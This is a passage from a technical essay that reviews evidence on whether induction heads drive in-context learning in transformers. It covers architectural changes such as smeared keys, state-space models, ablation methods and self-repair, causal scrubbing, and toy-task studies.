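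The most detailed evidence against a shared cause comes from a very small model. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters through training. They divided training into stages using a measure of how many ways the weights can vary without changing the loss, and then looked at what the model learned in each stage:

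| Training steps | What develops |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens; the future induction circuit's heads begin to compose |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the token-loss difference rises |

The heads thus started to compose thousands of steps before the jump. If composition alone were enough to improve in-context learning, the improvement should have come earlier, but it came when the induction circuit was complete. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which learning to compose immediately brings a broad improvement. But Hoogland and colleagues studied a two-layer model without MLPs, which has little room for other mechanisms. A 40-layer model could complete several circuits at once.

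### What can change while the score stays flat

The token-loss difference can stay constant while the mechanisms behind it change during training, just as it can be the same in small and large models that work differently. Loss at the 50th token keeps falling after the phase change, so the same 0.4 nats may come to depend on new mechanisms. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their argument stronger for the phase change than for the finished model, which is the one people use.

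In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), Lv, Xie and colleagues found that models' ability to copy from the prompt improved sharply long after their token-loss difference had levelled off. They trained 12-layer models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. The token-loss difference settled at about 0.5 nats after only 1.85 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave the models a prompt containing 50 random sequences followed by the start of one of them, which the model had to complete with the correct six tokens. Accuracy was low until about 10 billion tokens and then surged at around 15 billion. Induction heads formed first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones.

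The test may exaggerate how suddenly copying improved. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time will get all six right only 12% of the time. At 95% per token, it will get all six right 74% of the time. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look like a surge. Even so, the models became much better at copying with no matching rise in the token-loss difference. Lv and colleagues infer that copying had already reached its limit on the training data, and that later falls in loss came mainly from other abilities. This is plausible, since copying in ordinary text is rarely as hard as picking one random sequence out of 50. But it would also make the token-loss difference a poor measure of how well a model's induction heads work.

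The heads also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked three models with about a billion active parameters. Induction heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training, but of all the heads in the early or final set, only about a third were in both. Some strong early heads faded, and others took up the role later. The mechanism can stay the same despite such changes. Tigges and colleagues found that a model kept the same method for choosing the right name even as different heads took over parts of it. Still, the heads that appear during the phase change are often not the ones at work in the finished model, so their early importance can't be assumed to last.

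The timing makes it very likely that induction heads produce some of the jump, particularly in small models, where the measurements are fine enough to show the curves rising together. But the majority claim depends on how much of the jump they produce, and more matching curves would not show that. It would be more informative to shift when induction heads form and see whether the jump shifts too. Changing the batch size is one way to do this, but when Aoyama and colleagues did so, they tracked only the heads and copying, not the token-loss difference. Batch size also affects everything else a model learns, so the heads and the jump might shift together because of a shared cause. A cleaner test would make induction heads easier to form while changing as little else as possible.

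## Changing the architecture so that induction heads form sooner

Olsson and colleagues went beyond matching curves by modifying small transformers so that induction needed only one layer, then checking whether the jump in token-loss difference moved.

If induction heads are the main source of the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with the changed architecture should show the jump too, and deeper models might show it earlier. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

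### Smeared keys

In a standard head, the key at each position describes that position only. The modification, called "smeared keys", mixes in the key from one place back:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the ordinary key of head *h* at position *j*, and $\tilde{k}_j^h$ is the key the head uses instead. The model learns one number, $\alpha^h$, for each head, and the function σ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key. Queries and values don't change.

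In the earlier example text, "a b c a b", c would continue the pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query for b scores 10 against the ordinary key for b and 0 against the others, and that the head has learned a proportion of 0.1.

1. At the third position, which holds c, nine-tenths of the key comes from the preceding b. It scores 9 against the query from the final b.
2. The second and fifth positions hold b but follow a, so only a tenth of their keys comes from b. They score 1, and the remaining two positions score 0.
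3. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and over 99.9% of the attention goes to the third position.
4. The value at the third position still describes c alone, so the head raises the logit of c.

The mixing replaces the previous-token head. The proportion matters because at 0.5 the second, third and fifth positions would all score 5 and share the attention equally. At 1 the head is standard, and the third position scores 0.

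The results matched what was predicted if induction heads are a main source of in-context learning. A one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way did not. A two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues write that the phase change also came earlier in "larger models", but they present smeared-key results only for models with one and two layers.

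The one-layer result also addresses the objection that the phase change happens when a model learns to compose its layers. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to compose with, yet it showed the jump once its keys carried information about the previous token. The jump therefore does not require composition, which may matter in a standard model mainly because it supplies that information.

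From these results, Olsson and colleagues call induction heads the "minimal mechanism" behind the jump. This means that induction heads can produce the jump in a model with few other mechanisms. It is a weaker claim than that induction heads account for most in-context learning, because it leaves open how much larger models get from other mechanisms.

### What else smeared keys make easier

Smeared keys give a head access to pairs of adjacent tokens, which is useful for more than induction. In a review, for example, a head in a standard one-layer model computes the same attention score for "good" whatever word comes before it. With smeared keys, the head can distinguish "not good" from "very good" and use the difference to predict a later word such as "disappointing". This would also reduce the loss late in a text, even if nothing in the text repeats.

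The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning both appeared earlier, as their hypothesis predicts. But if smeared keys help with all kinds of pair matching, induction heads and other pair-matching heads could both form early and contribute to the improvement. Removing the induction heads from a trained smeared-key model would help show how much of the improvement depends on them.

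*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) has since tested a similar modification in a much larger trial. The modification mixes each position's keys and values with those from the previous position, using four learned numbers per head. A head that takes its keys from the previous position and its values from the current one performs induction in the same way as a smeared-key head. On an artificial copying task, a one-layer model with this change learned induction perfectly and faster than a standard two-layer model, while a standard one-layer model struggled.

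Smearing the keys made no difference to how well models memorised fixed three-token sequences, so it does not simply improve everything that involves neighbouring tokens. This is some support for attributing the smeared-key result to induction, although memorising sequences in the weights is a different skill from matching pairs in the prompt.

With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the modified model averaged 38.6% on a set of benchmarks, against 36.5% for the standard model. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8% and 38.1%. Xu and colleagues take the improvement as implicit evidence that induction matters for language modelling. They did not measure the token-loss difference, but they did compare the 2.9-billion-parameter models with and without worked examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

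| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.1% | 37.3% | 4.1 points |
| Shifted keys and values | 37.1% | 40.9% | 3.8 points |

The modified model does better than the original both with and without worked examples, but the examples help it no more than they help the original. If easier induction mainly helped models learn from worked examples, they should have helped the modified model more. Even zero-shot questions contain some context, though, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the change may help the model compare the answer options.

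Some of the benefit may have nothing to do with induction. At a very high learning rate, the standard model failed to train in all five runs, while the modified model trained successfully in all five. Xu and colleagues suggest that mixing neighbouring keys and values makes optimisation smoother. Smeared keys might do the same, which could make the phase change happen earlier in a two-layer model. Smoother optimisation is a poor explanation for the one-layer result, though, because ordinary one-layer models never show the jump.

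In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, only 17 of the 128 sets of keys and values learned the induction arrangement, in which keys come mostly from the previous token and values mostly from the current one. In 102 sets, keys and values came mostly from the same token. These counts don't measure how much induction contributes, since the model can still build induction heads from two layers in the usual way, and a few heads may have a large effect.

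### In-context learning without attention

Models without attention heads cannot have induction heads, but some of them still learn in context. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on synthetic text. LSTMs with 28 million parameters outperformed the transformers, with accuracies of 95.8% to 99.2% on in-context tasks in three versions of the data.

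Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that this seems in tension with their hypothesis. They reply that the text came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. They suspect that LSTMs are better at simulating such a process and that the process's structure gives transformers no advantage. This is plausible, because an LSTM can keep a running estimate of the hidden state without looking back at particular words. On natural text, where names and phrases recur, LSTMs do worse than transformers on late tokens. If the reply is right, the hypothesis can still hold for transformers trained on natural text, but in-context learning doesn't always require induction.

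State-space models are a more recent alternative to transformers. They compress the text so far into a state of fixed size and update it at each token, so they cannot go back to an earlier word that is not stored in that state. The best known is Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023). *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) examined the intermediate layers of pretrained Mamba models and found that the models solve in-context tasks incrementally, much as transformers do.

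Mamba also performs induction. To trace how a Mamba model completes a repeated pair, A followed by B, *Towards Universality* (2024) replaced activations along particular paths and measured the effect on the logit of B. The most important state was in layer 17. A short convolution, which mixes each position's input with those of the few positions before it, brought information about A and B into this state at the position just after B. When A appeared again, the model retrieved B from the state. The paper concludes that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, though it could not explain why Mamba stores the pair one position late.

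Mamba's convolution works much like smeared keys, so removing it is roughly the reverse of the smeared-key experiment. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small two-layer models on lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. Transformers solved the task perfectly, and the best Mamba model gave the correct answer a probability of about 90%. Mamba failed without the convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but it could learn the task once the convolution also covered the previous token.

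To find where each model stored the pairs, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant letter in the list, then restored the original activations at one position at a time before the second layer. In the transformer, restoring them at the number after that letter repaired the answer, as expected from the two-head circuit. In most Mamba models, restoring them repaired the answer only at the final letter, because the first layer had already done the whole lookup. Tests inside that layer showed that the convolution carries the letter's identity to the position after the number, the same delay that *Towards Universality* found. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model first links the letter to the number and then retrieves the number.

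On a second task, the linked items could be several tokens apart. Mamba still learned this task without the convolution, using two layers much as a transformer does. So the same function can develop from different components, depending on the task and what the architecture makes easy.

*From Markov to Laplace* (2025) found something similar for statistical patterns. A single-layer Mamba, unlike a single-layer transformer, can learn from the prompt how likely each token is to follow each other token, and the convolution is again essential. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), Bick, Xing and Gu describe a more general two-stage mechanism, which they found in both pretrained transformers and pretrained state-space models. One component summarises a segment of the prompt, such as an answer option, at a single token, and a later component retrieves the relevant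 summary.

Mamba is weaker at copying, however. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba recognises repeated patterns but needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. Part of the problem is that Mamba has difficulty learning to copy. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024), Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues found that replacing one layer of an eight-layer Mamba with a single attention head enabled it to copy. Initialising Mamba's own layers to be closer to attention also helped.

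These results count against the strict claim that in-context learning depends on a particular kind of attention head. They are compatible with the broader claim that models of natural text need some way to find what followed a similar context earlier, and that transformers use induction heads to do this. None of the results measures how much this function contributes to the token-loss difference.

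### Building induction in

Researchers can also build induction into a model instead of waiting for it to develop. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, first compared ten architectures on artificial languages. Each language was defined by a randomly generated machine with up to 12 states, and the machine's current state determined which symbols could come next. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the model had to predict symbols that the language allowed. The test languages did not appear in training.

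Transformers did much better than LSTMs, Mamba and the other architectures, most of which did worse than simple statistical methods unless they had a great deal of training data. Yet nine of the ten architectures could learn a basic lookup task with 5,000 training examples. A model that passes a simple test of induction may therefore still learn poorly from richer contexts.

Inside one transformer, Akyürek and colleagues found a head that matched the last two symbols instead of one. Given "A B C … A B", it attended to C. They call such heads n-gram heads, and built versions with fixed attention into other models. If position *i* holds the current token, a built-in head that matches *n* tokens attends equally to every earlier position *j* for which

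$$x_{j-k} = x_{i-k+1} \quad \text{for } k = 1,\ldots,n$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position *j*. With *n* = 1, this is the literal induction rule. The model learns only what to do with the information the head retrieves. They added these heads to RetNet and GLA, two architectures that replace standard attention with a running summary, and measured how often the predicted symbol was one the language allowed:

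| Built-in heads | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 52.6% |
| Matching one token | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| Matching one and two tokens | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Matching one, two and three tokens | 94.0% | 94.6% |

An ordinary transformer scored 92.6%. Literal induction closed most of the gap for GLA but little of it for RetNet, and both reached the transformer's level only with the two-token match. This is good evidence that the two models lacked the function itself, at least on a task where counting recent sequences works well.

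The heads also helped on natural text. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens, replacing two ordinary layers with sets of built-in heads that had the same number of parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell by 4.2% for RetNet, 2.6% for GLA and 6.7% for the transformer. GLA improved by only 0.7% when all its built-in heads matched a single token, so most of its gain depended on longer matches.

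The transformer gained most, which is surprising because it can form induction heads of its own. Its built-in heads work from the start of training and match exactly, whereas learned ones take time to form and may match less reliably. The 6.7% fall equals about 0.07 nats per token, averaged over all positions. This is the gain from adding induction to a model that can already learn it, so the heads an ordinary transformer develops could contribute much more. Estimating their contribution requires removing them from a trained model.

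## Removing heads and reading weights in small models

Olsson and colleagues ablated, or removed, attention heads from their small models one at a time and measured how the token-loss difference changed. They consider this by far their strongest evidence because it directly tests whether a trained model uses its induction heads. How much it proves depends on what replaces the head's output and how the rest of the model responds.

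### What to put in a head's place

During training, a model's later layers adapt to a residual stream that contains every head's output. Removing a head therefore means putting something else where its output would be. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) compares three common replacements:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts.
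- Resampling ablation uses the head's output on a different, randomly chosen text.

Zeros may be unlike anything the head normally writes. If a head adds roughly the same large vector at every position, later layers may depend on that vector even though it carries no information about the text. Zeroing the head then does damage unrelated to its apparent job. Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but an average can also be unrealistic. A head that always writes either +1 or −1 might average 0, which it never writes. Resampling always supplies a realistic output, but from the wrong text, so an induction head might promote "Dursley" in the middle of a recipe. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, prefers resampling because it keeps the head's usual range of outputs and breaks only their connection to the current text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead proposes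 replacing the head's output with the constant that does the least damage.

Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation, and the choice of ablation method can even reverse a result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model. The correct token's logit sometimes rose, although the head had been pushing it up. The cause was LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. For another head in the same model, on the tokens it helped most, this factor shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling.

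Removing a component tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, a researcher removes everything the hypothesis treats as unimportant and checks that the model still performs well. The results can differ. For example, a previous-token head may be necessary for induction but can't perform it alone. If two heads do the same job, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

### When other components compensate

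GPT-2 small has a well-studied case of such redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three name-mover heads help the model answer "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads that do little in the intact model take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

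Rushing and Nanda measure this compensation, which they call self-repair, by comparing two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models. It usually made up only part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. LayerNorm alone may account for about 30% of self-repair. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair to two copy-suppression heads. Removing the name-mover heads weakens the prediction of "Mary", so these two heads suppress it less.

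A small effect from removing one induction head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little. If its backups are also induction heads, removing them one at a time understates their combined effect. If the backups work differently, the model can work without induction even though it normally uses it.

### Why attention-only models are easier to measure

Olsson and colleagues limited these complications with a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which runs the model twice on the same text:

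1. In the first pass, they record every head's attention weights and discard the predictions.
2. In the second pass, they replace one head's output with zeros and force all heads to use the recorded weights.

Later heads still attend to the same positions, but they no longer read the removed head's output there. The method therefore misses any effect a head has on where later heads attend. The previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit only through this effect, so the method can make it look unimportant even when induction depends on it.

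In exchange, the arithmetic becomes simple. In an attention-only model, the logits at position *i* are

$$\text{logits}_i = \frac{1}{s_i}\Big(e_i + \sum_h o_i^h\Big)W_U$$

Here $e_i$ is the initial vector for the current token, $o_i^h$ is the output of head *h*, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts vectors to logits, and $s_i$ is the LayerNorm factor. The first term depends only on the current token, so in-context learning can come only from the heads' terms. With the attention weights fixed, each head's output is a linear function of its input. Apart from LayerNorm's rescaling, zeroing a head subtracts every term that passes through it.

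The induction heads in these models formed in the last layer, so no later head can compensate for their removal or malfunction because of it. The main remaining complication is LayerNorm.

Even in small models, the effects of removing individual heads on the loss don't simply add. Suppose a model would give the correct token a probability of 50% without two particular heads, and each head adds 3 to that token's logit. The probability is 95.3% with one head and 99.8% with both. Removing either head from the full model raises the loss by only 0.05 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.69. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that ablating heads one at a time can hide the importance of heads that do similar things.

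### What the ablations found

Olsson and colleagues ablated each of the 252 heads in the six attention-only models, which have 12 heads per layer, at 200 training snapshots. They evaluated each of these 50,400 ablations on 10,000 texts. They concluded that induction heads seem to account for nearly all in-context learning in these models, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

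That is much stronger evidence than the timing, because removing induction heads should have made little difference if they had merely appeared alongside the real cause of the jump. The result also holds at the end of training, where the argument from timing was weak. Olsson and colleagues did not remove all the induction heads together, which would have shown directly how much of the 0.4 nats was left. But removing heads one at a time is more likely to understate the contribution of similar heads than to exaggerate it, so I expect that removing them together would strengthen the conclusion.

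They also compared the effect of each ablation with the phase change. For a fixed set of 10,000 tokens, they measured how much the loss on each token changed between the start and end of the phase change. They then checked whether removing a head changed these losses in the same direction or the opposite one. Removing induction heads changed them in the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the phase change.

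A few results did not fit, and the paper leaves them unexplained:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that was not an induction head developed in the second half of training. Removing it also looked like undoing the phase change.
- In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others.
- In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects were much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models.

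The first exception could be a head that matches patterns in real text but fails the test on random tokens, or it could do something else. Either way, the behavioural definition doesn't pick out exactly the heads that matter. Two exceptions among hundreds of heads don't overturn the main result, but the first developed late, which shows that new mechanisms can form after the phase change.

The small models with MLPs gave broadly similar results, but these are harder to interpret. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of signals from different heads, so in-context learning is no longer close to a sum of separate contributions. Removing a head that had no meaningful role might still shift the input to some neurons enough to disrupt them, which would exaggerate the head's importance. Or a neuron might normally use two heads but work reasonably well with one, which would hide the importance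 of both. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of the induction heads also formed in the second-to-last layer, where later components can compensate for their loss. Olsson and colleagues therefore call the ablations only suggestive about the main mechanism in these models.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes no ablations of its full-scale models. Larger models have more heads, and each run takes more compute, so by the paper's estimate, testing every head in a model with 1,000 times as many parameters takes about 10,000 times as much compute. Other researchers have since removed selected heads from large models, as in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024).

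### Evidence from the weights

Researchers can also use the weights of a two-layer attention-only model to work out what an induction head should do, without running the model. Elhage and colleagues first looked for composition between the two layers and found that the induction heads' keys depended strongly on the output of a previous-token head.

They then examined the two steps of the mechanism, each of which reduces to a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

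$$M_{\text{match}} = W_E W_{QK}\big(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)^{\top}W_E^{\top} \qquad\qquad M_{\text{copy}} = W_E W_{OV} W_U$$

$W_E$ converts tokens to vectors, $W_{QK}$ compares queries with keys, and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the previous-token head. Each entry of the first matrix is the attention score when the current token is the row's token and the token before the attended position is the column's token. Each entry of the second is the change in one token's logit from attending to another. An induction head needs large values on the diagonal of both matrices, where the row and column tokens are the same, so that it attends to tokens that follow earlier copies of the current token and makes the attended tokens more probable.

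With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the copying matrix is a combination of tokens whose effect on the logits is the same combination, multiplied by a number called the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises their own logits. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but the induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both matrices. This tested the theory, because strong composition with a previous-token head could also have produced negative eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, though, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

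Olsson and colleagues found that these weight-based measures agreed well with their behavioural tests in small attention-only models. This supports using the behavioural definition in those models. It also gives a reason to expect some in-context learning from any induction head, since a longer text offers more earlier cases to look up.

They extend the claim from "some" to "most" by arguing that a two-layer attention-only model has no strong alternative to induction heads. The only other candidate they see is the basic copying head, which repeats earlier words wherever they seem plausible. One-layer models also have these heads but never show the large gain. Elhage and colleagues had also tested chains of heads, in which one head passes on what another has copied, and found that they had little effect on the loss of their two-layer model.

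This argument by elimination is reasonable, but it works only if the list of candidates is complete. A bug in Elhage and colleagues' software had hidden some of the composition in their model. Chris Olah, a co-author, later reported that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens. This more complex induction may still count as induction, but the correction shows how easily a list of mechanisms can miss something. Olsson and colleagues rate the argument from weights as weak evidence for the majority claim, and only in small attention-only models.

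### How well a simple rule reproduces the heads

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing that it works as researchers think. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of how heads work in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His team trained two-layer attention-only models and replaced the attention weights of particular heads with idealised versions. Their scale runs from 0% for removing the head to 100% for leaving it intact.

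Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. Making the induction head attend only to exact `[A][B] … [A]` matches, or to the first token when there was no match, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens, `[A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C]`, recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the loss difference therefore depended on attention that neither rule captured.

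*Causal Scrubbing* set a harder test. The method takes a hypothesis about which information each part of a model uses, replaces all other information with activations from random texts, and measures how much of the performance survives. Redwood Research applied it to a two-layer attention-only model, on text where the last token was one after which induction often helps. Resampling the induction heads' outputs raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats, and the percentages below are shares of that difference. The textbook account of induction did poorly:

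| Part of the induction head | What the simple hypothesis lets it use | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Value (what it copies) | The attended token | 90% |
| Key (what it offers for matching) | The token before the attended one | 79% |
| Query (what it looks for) | The current token | 51% |
| All three together | All of the above | 35% |

The researchers then let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and let queries and values use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also accounted separately for three first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. With these changes, the hypothesis recovered 86%.

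The first figure is lower than Scherlis's 65% partly because the tests differ. Scherlis replaced only the final attention weights, whereas scrubbing restricted the inputs to the queries, keys and values at once. In both tests, longer matches closed part of the gap, which fits Olah's correction.

The 35% is a share of what these particular heads contribute, not of in-context learning as a whole. The other 65% also comes from the heads, but the simple rule doesn't explain it. The ablation results hold whatever the heads compute, but using them to measure induction assumes that a head's entire output is induction. The unexplained part could include the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis needs, and it could also include other kinds of computation. Neither test separates the two. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *Causal Scrubbing*, later concluded that induction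 heads are "not the simple circuit which many people claimed".

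## Toy tasks and the inference from small models to large ones

In Redwood Research's tests, the textbook rule left most of the contribution of a small model's induction heads unexplained. The rest is hard to identify because many kinds of pattern matching help a model predict ordinary text. Many researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial data whose rule they know. The rule changes from one prompt to the next, so the model can't store the answers in its weights. Researchers can then work out what several possible algorithms would predict and check which one the model's predictions, attention and weights resemble.

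Experiments on toy tasks can show that transformers are able to learn an algorithm and what helps or hinders them, but not how much that algorithm is needed to predict natural text.

### Counting what came next

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens. The best prediction is close to a simple count:

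$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Here *i* is the current token, $c_{ij}$ is how often *j* has followed it so far, $N_i$ is how often any token has followed it, and *k* is the number of possible tokens. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the current one has appeared eight times before, followed by "a" five of those times. The estimate for "a" is 6/11, or about 55%.

The trained models came close to the best possible predictions, using the two-head circuit with one difference. The second-layer head spread its attention over all the tokens that had followed the current one, so its output was a tally instead of a copy of one token. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. The models went through three stages on the way:

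1. They gave every token the same probability.
2. They favoured tokens that had been common in the sequence, whatever the current token was.
3. They favoured tokens that had followed the current one.

The models counted single tokens for a long time, then quickly switched to counting pairs. A one-layer transformer never made the switch. Language models also have a small token-loss difference before their phase change, which could come partly from counting frequent words.

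The simpler method seems to have slowed the models' learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where single-token counts were useless, the models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this study assumed unlimited training data and did not test how well the models perform when the distribution of chains changes.

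### Partial matches

Strict counting works badly when the next token depends on several previous ones, because exact repeats of a long context are rare. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that the two-layer circuit can also use partial matches. In the simplest version, the probability of token *m* is

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} e^{\beta r_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta r_s}}$$

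For each earlier position *s*, $r_s$ is the number of places at which the tokens just before *s* agree with the most recent tokens of the text. The number β sets how strict the matching is. Suppose the circuit compares two tokens and β is 3. An earlier position then has a weight of about 403 if both tokens match, 20 if one does and 1 if neither does. With one full match, ten partial matches and 50 positions that don't match at all, the full match gets 62% of the attention and the partial matches share 31%. Without the full match, the partial matches would share 80%. The circuit uses shorter or incomplete matches when there is no better match, and it becomes a strict counter only when β is very large.

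D'Angelo and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depended on the previous two. The models, including a standard transformer with an MLP and LayerNorm, learned this soft matching. In one version of the task, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, and the fully trained models gave more weight to a match on the most recent token than to one on the token before it. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers predicted as well as these models did.

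When induction heads find no match, they attend to the marker at the start of the sequence. In D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit, attention to this marker adds the same small amount to every token's count, which prevents overconfident predictions when there are only a few matches.

These results make the idea of a "fuzzy" induction head more precise, but they cover only part of what Olsson and colleagues meant by it. The circuit tolerates mismatches at some positions, but at each position it counts only identical tokens as a match, not tokens with similar meanings. Soft matching could account for some of the attention that Redwood Research's stricter rules missed, though none of these studies tested that on natural text.

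### What an induction head needs in order to form

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a small transformer to label a target item. Each prompt contained eight labelled items followed by the target, and at least one of the eight belonged to the target's class. The model could either memorise the label for each class or find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. Tests on new classes showed which strategy it had learned.

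The model was more likely to use the prompt when there were many classes, when items of the same class varied more, or when a class appeared several times in one prompt. When a few classes were common and many were rare, like words in natural language, it learned both to use the prompt and to recall classes it had memorized in training. This gives some reason to expect induction in language models, since text often contains rare names that recur within a document.

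The model first learned to guess among the labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Accuracy then jumped to nearly 100% as an induction head formed. Reddy explains the jump with a simplified model, in which the attention from the target to the correct label is

$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = a\,\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+N}$$

There are *N* labelled items, *b* is how strongly first-layer tokens prefer the token just before them, and *a* is how strongly the second layer responds to a match. With eight items, some illustrative values give:

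| Previous-token preference *b* | Match strength *a* | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 5.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 87.8% |

Neither part does much without the other, so the training signal to improve them is weak at first. A version with only these two adjustable numbers and a classifier on top responded to changes in the data the same way the full network did.

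In Reddy's task, guessing among the labels in the prompt seems to have helped the induction head form. When every prompt contained all the possible labels, this guess was no better than chance, and only two of six training runs reached the full solution. Edelman and colleagues found that predicting from single-token counts instead delayed the induction head. A simpler kind of in-context learning can therefore speed up induction or delay it, depending on the task.

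Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training. Their prompts showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then a third character from one of the two classes. They forced some parts of a two-layer attention-only model to work perfectly from the start, a technique they call clamping, and watched how the remaining parts learned:

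| What the model had from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Abruptly, over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Abruptly, much as before |
| All of the first layer's work | More abruptly, over about 75,000 steps |
| Everything except matching | Almost smoothly |
| Everything except copying | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step developing together. Earlier work had mostly taken copying for granted.

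This bears somewhat on the worry that the phase change happens when a model learns to compose its layers, and that induction heads are only one result. In Singh and colleagues' model, the matching step includes learning to use the first layer's output, and it improved almost smoothly when the other parts were in place. So an induction circuit can form abruptly without a sudden general improvement in composition. The experiment doesn't rule out such an improvement in a language model, where many circuits develop at once.

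Singh and colleagues also found that several induction heads did the same job. The full model was 99.99% accurate. Removing its strongest head lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, and that head alone could reach about 98%. This redundancy shows why removing heads one at a time can make induction look unimportant.

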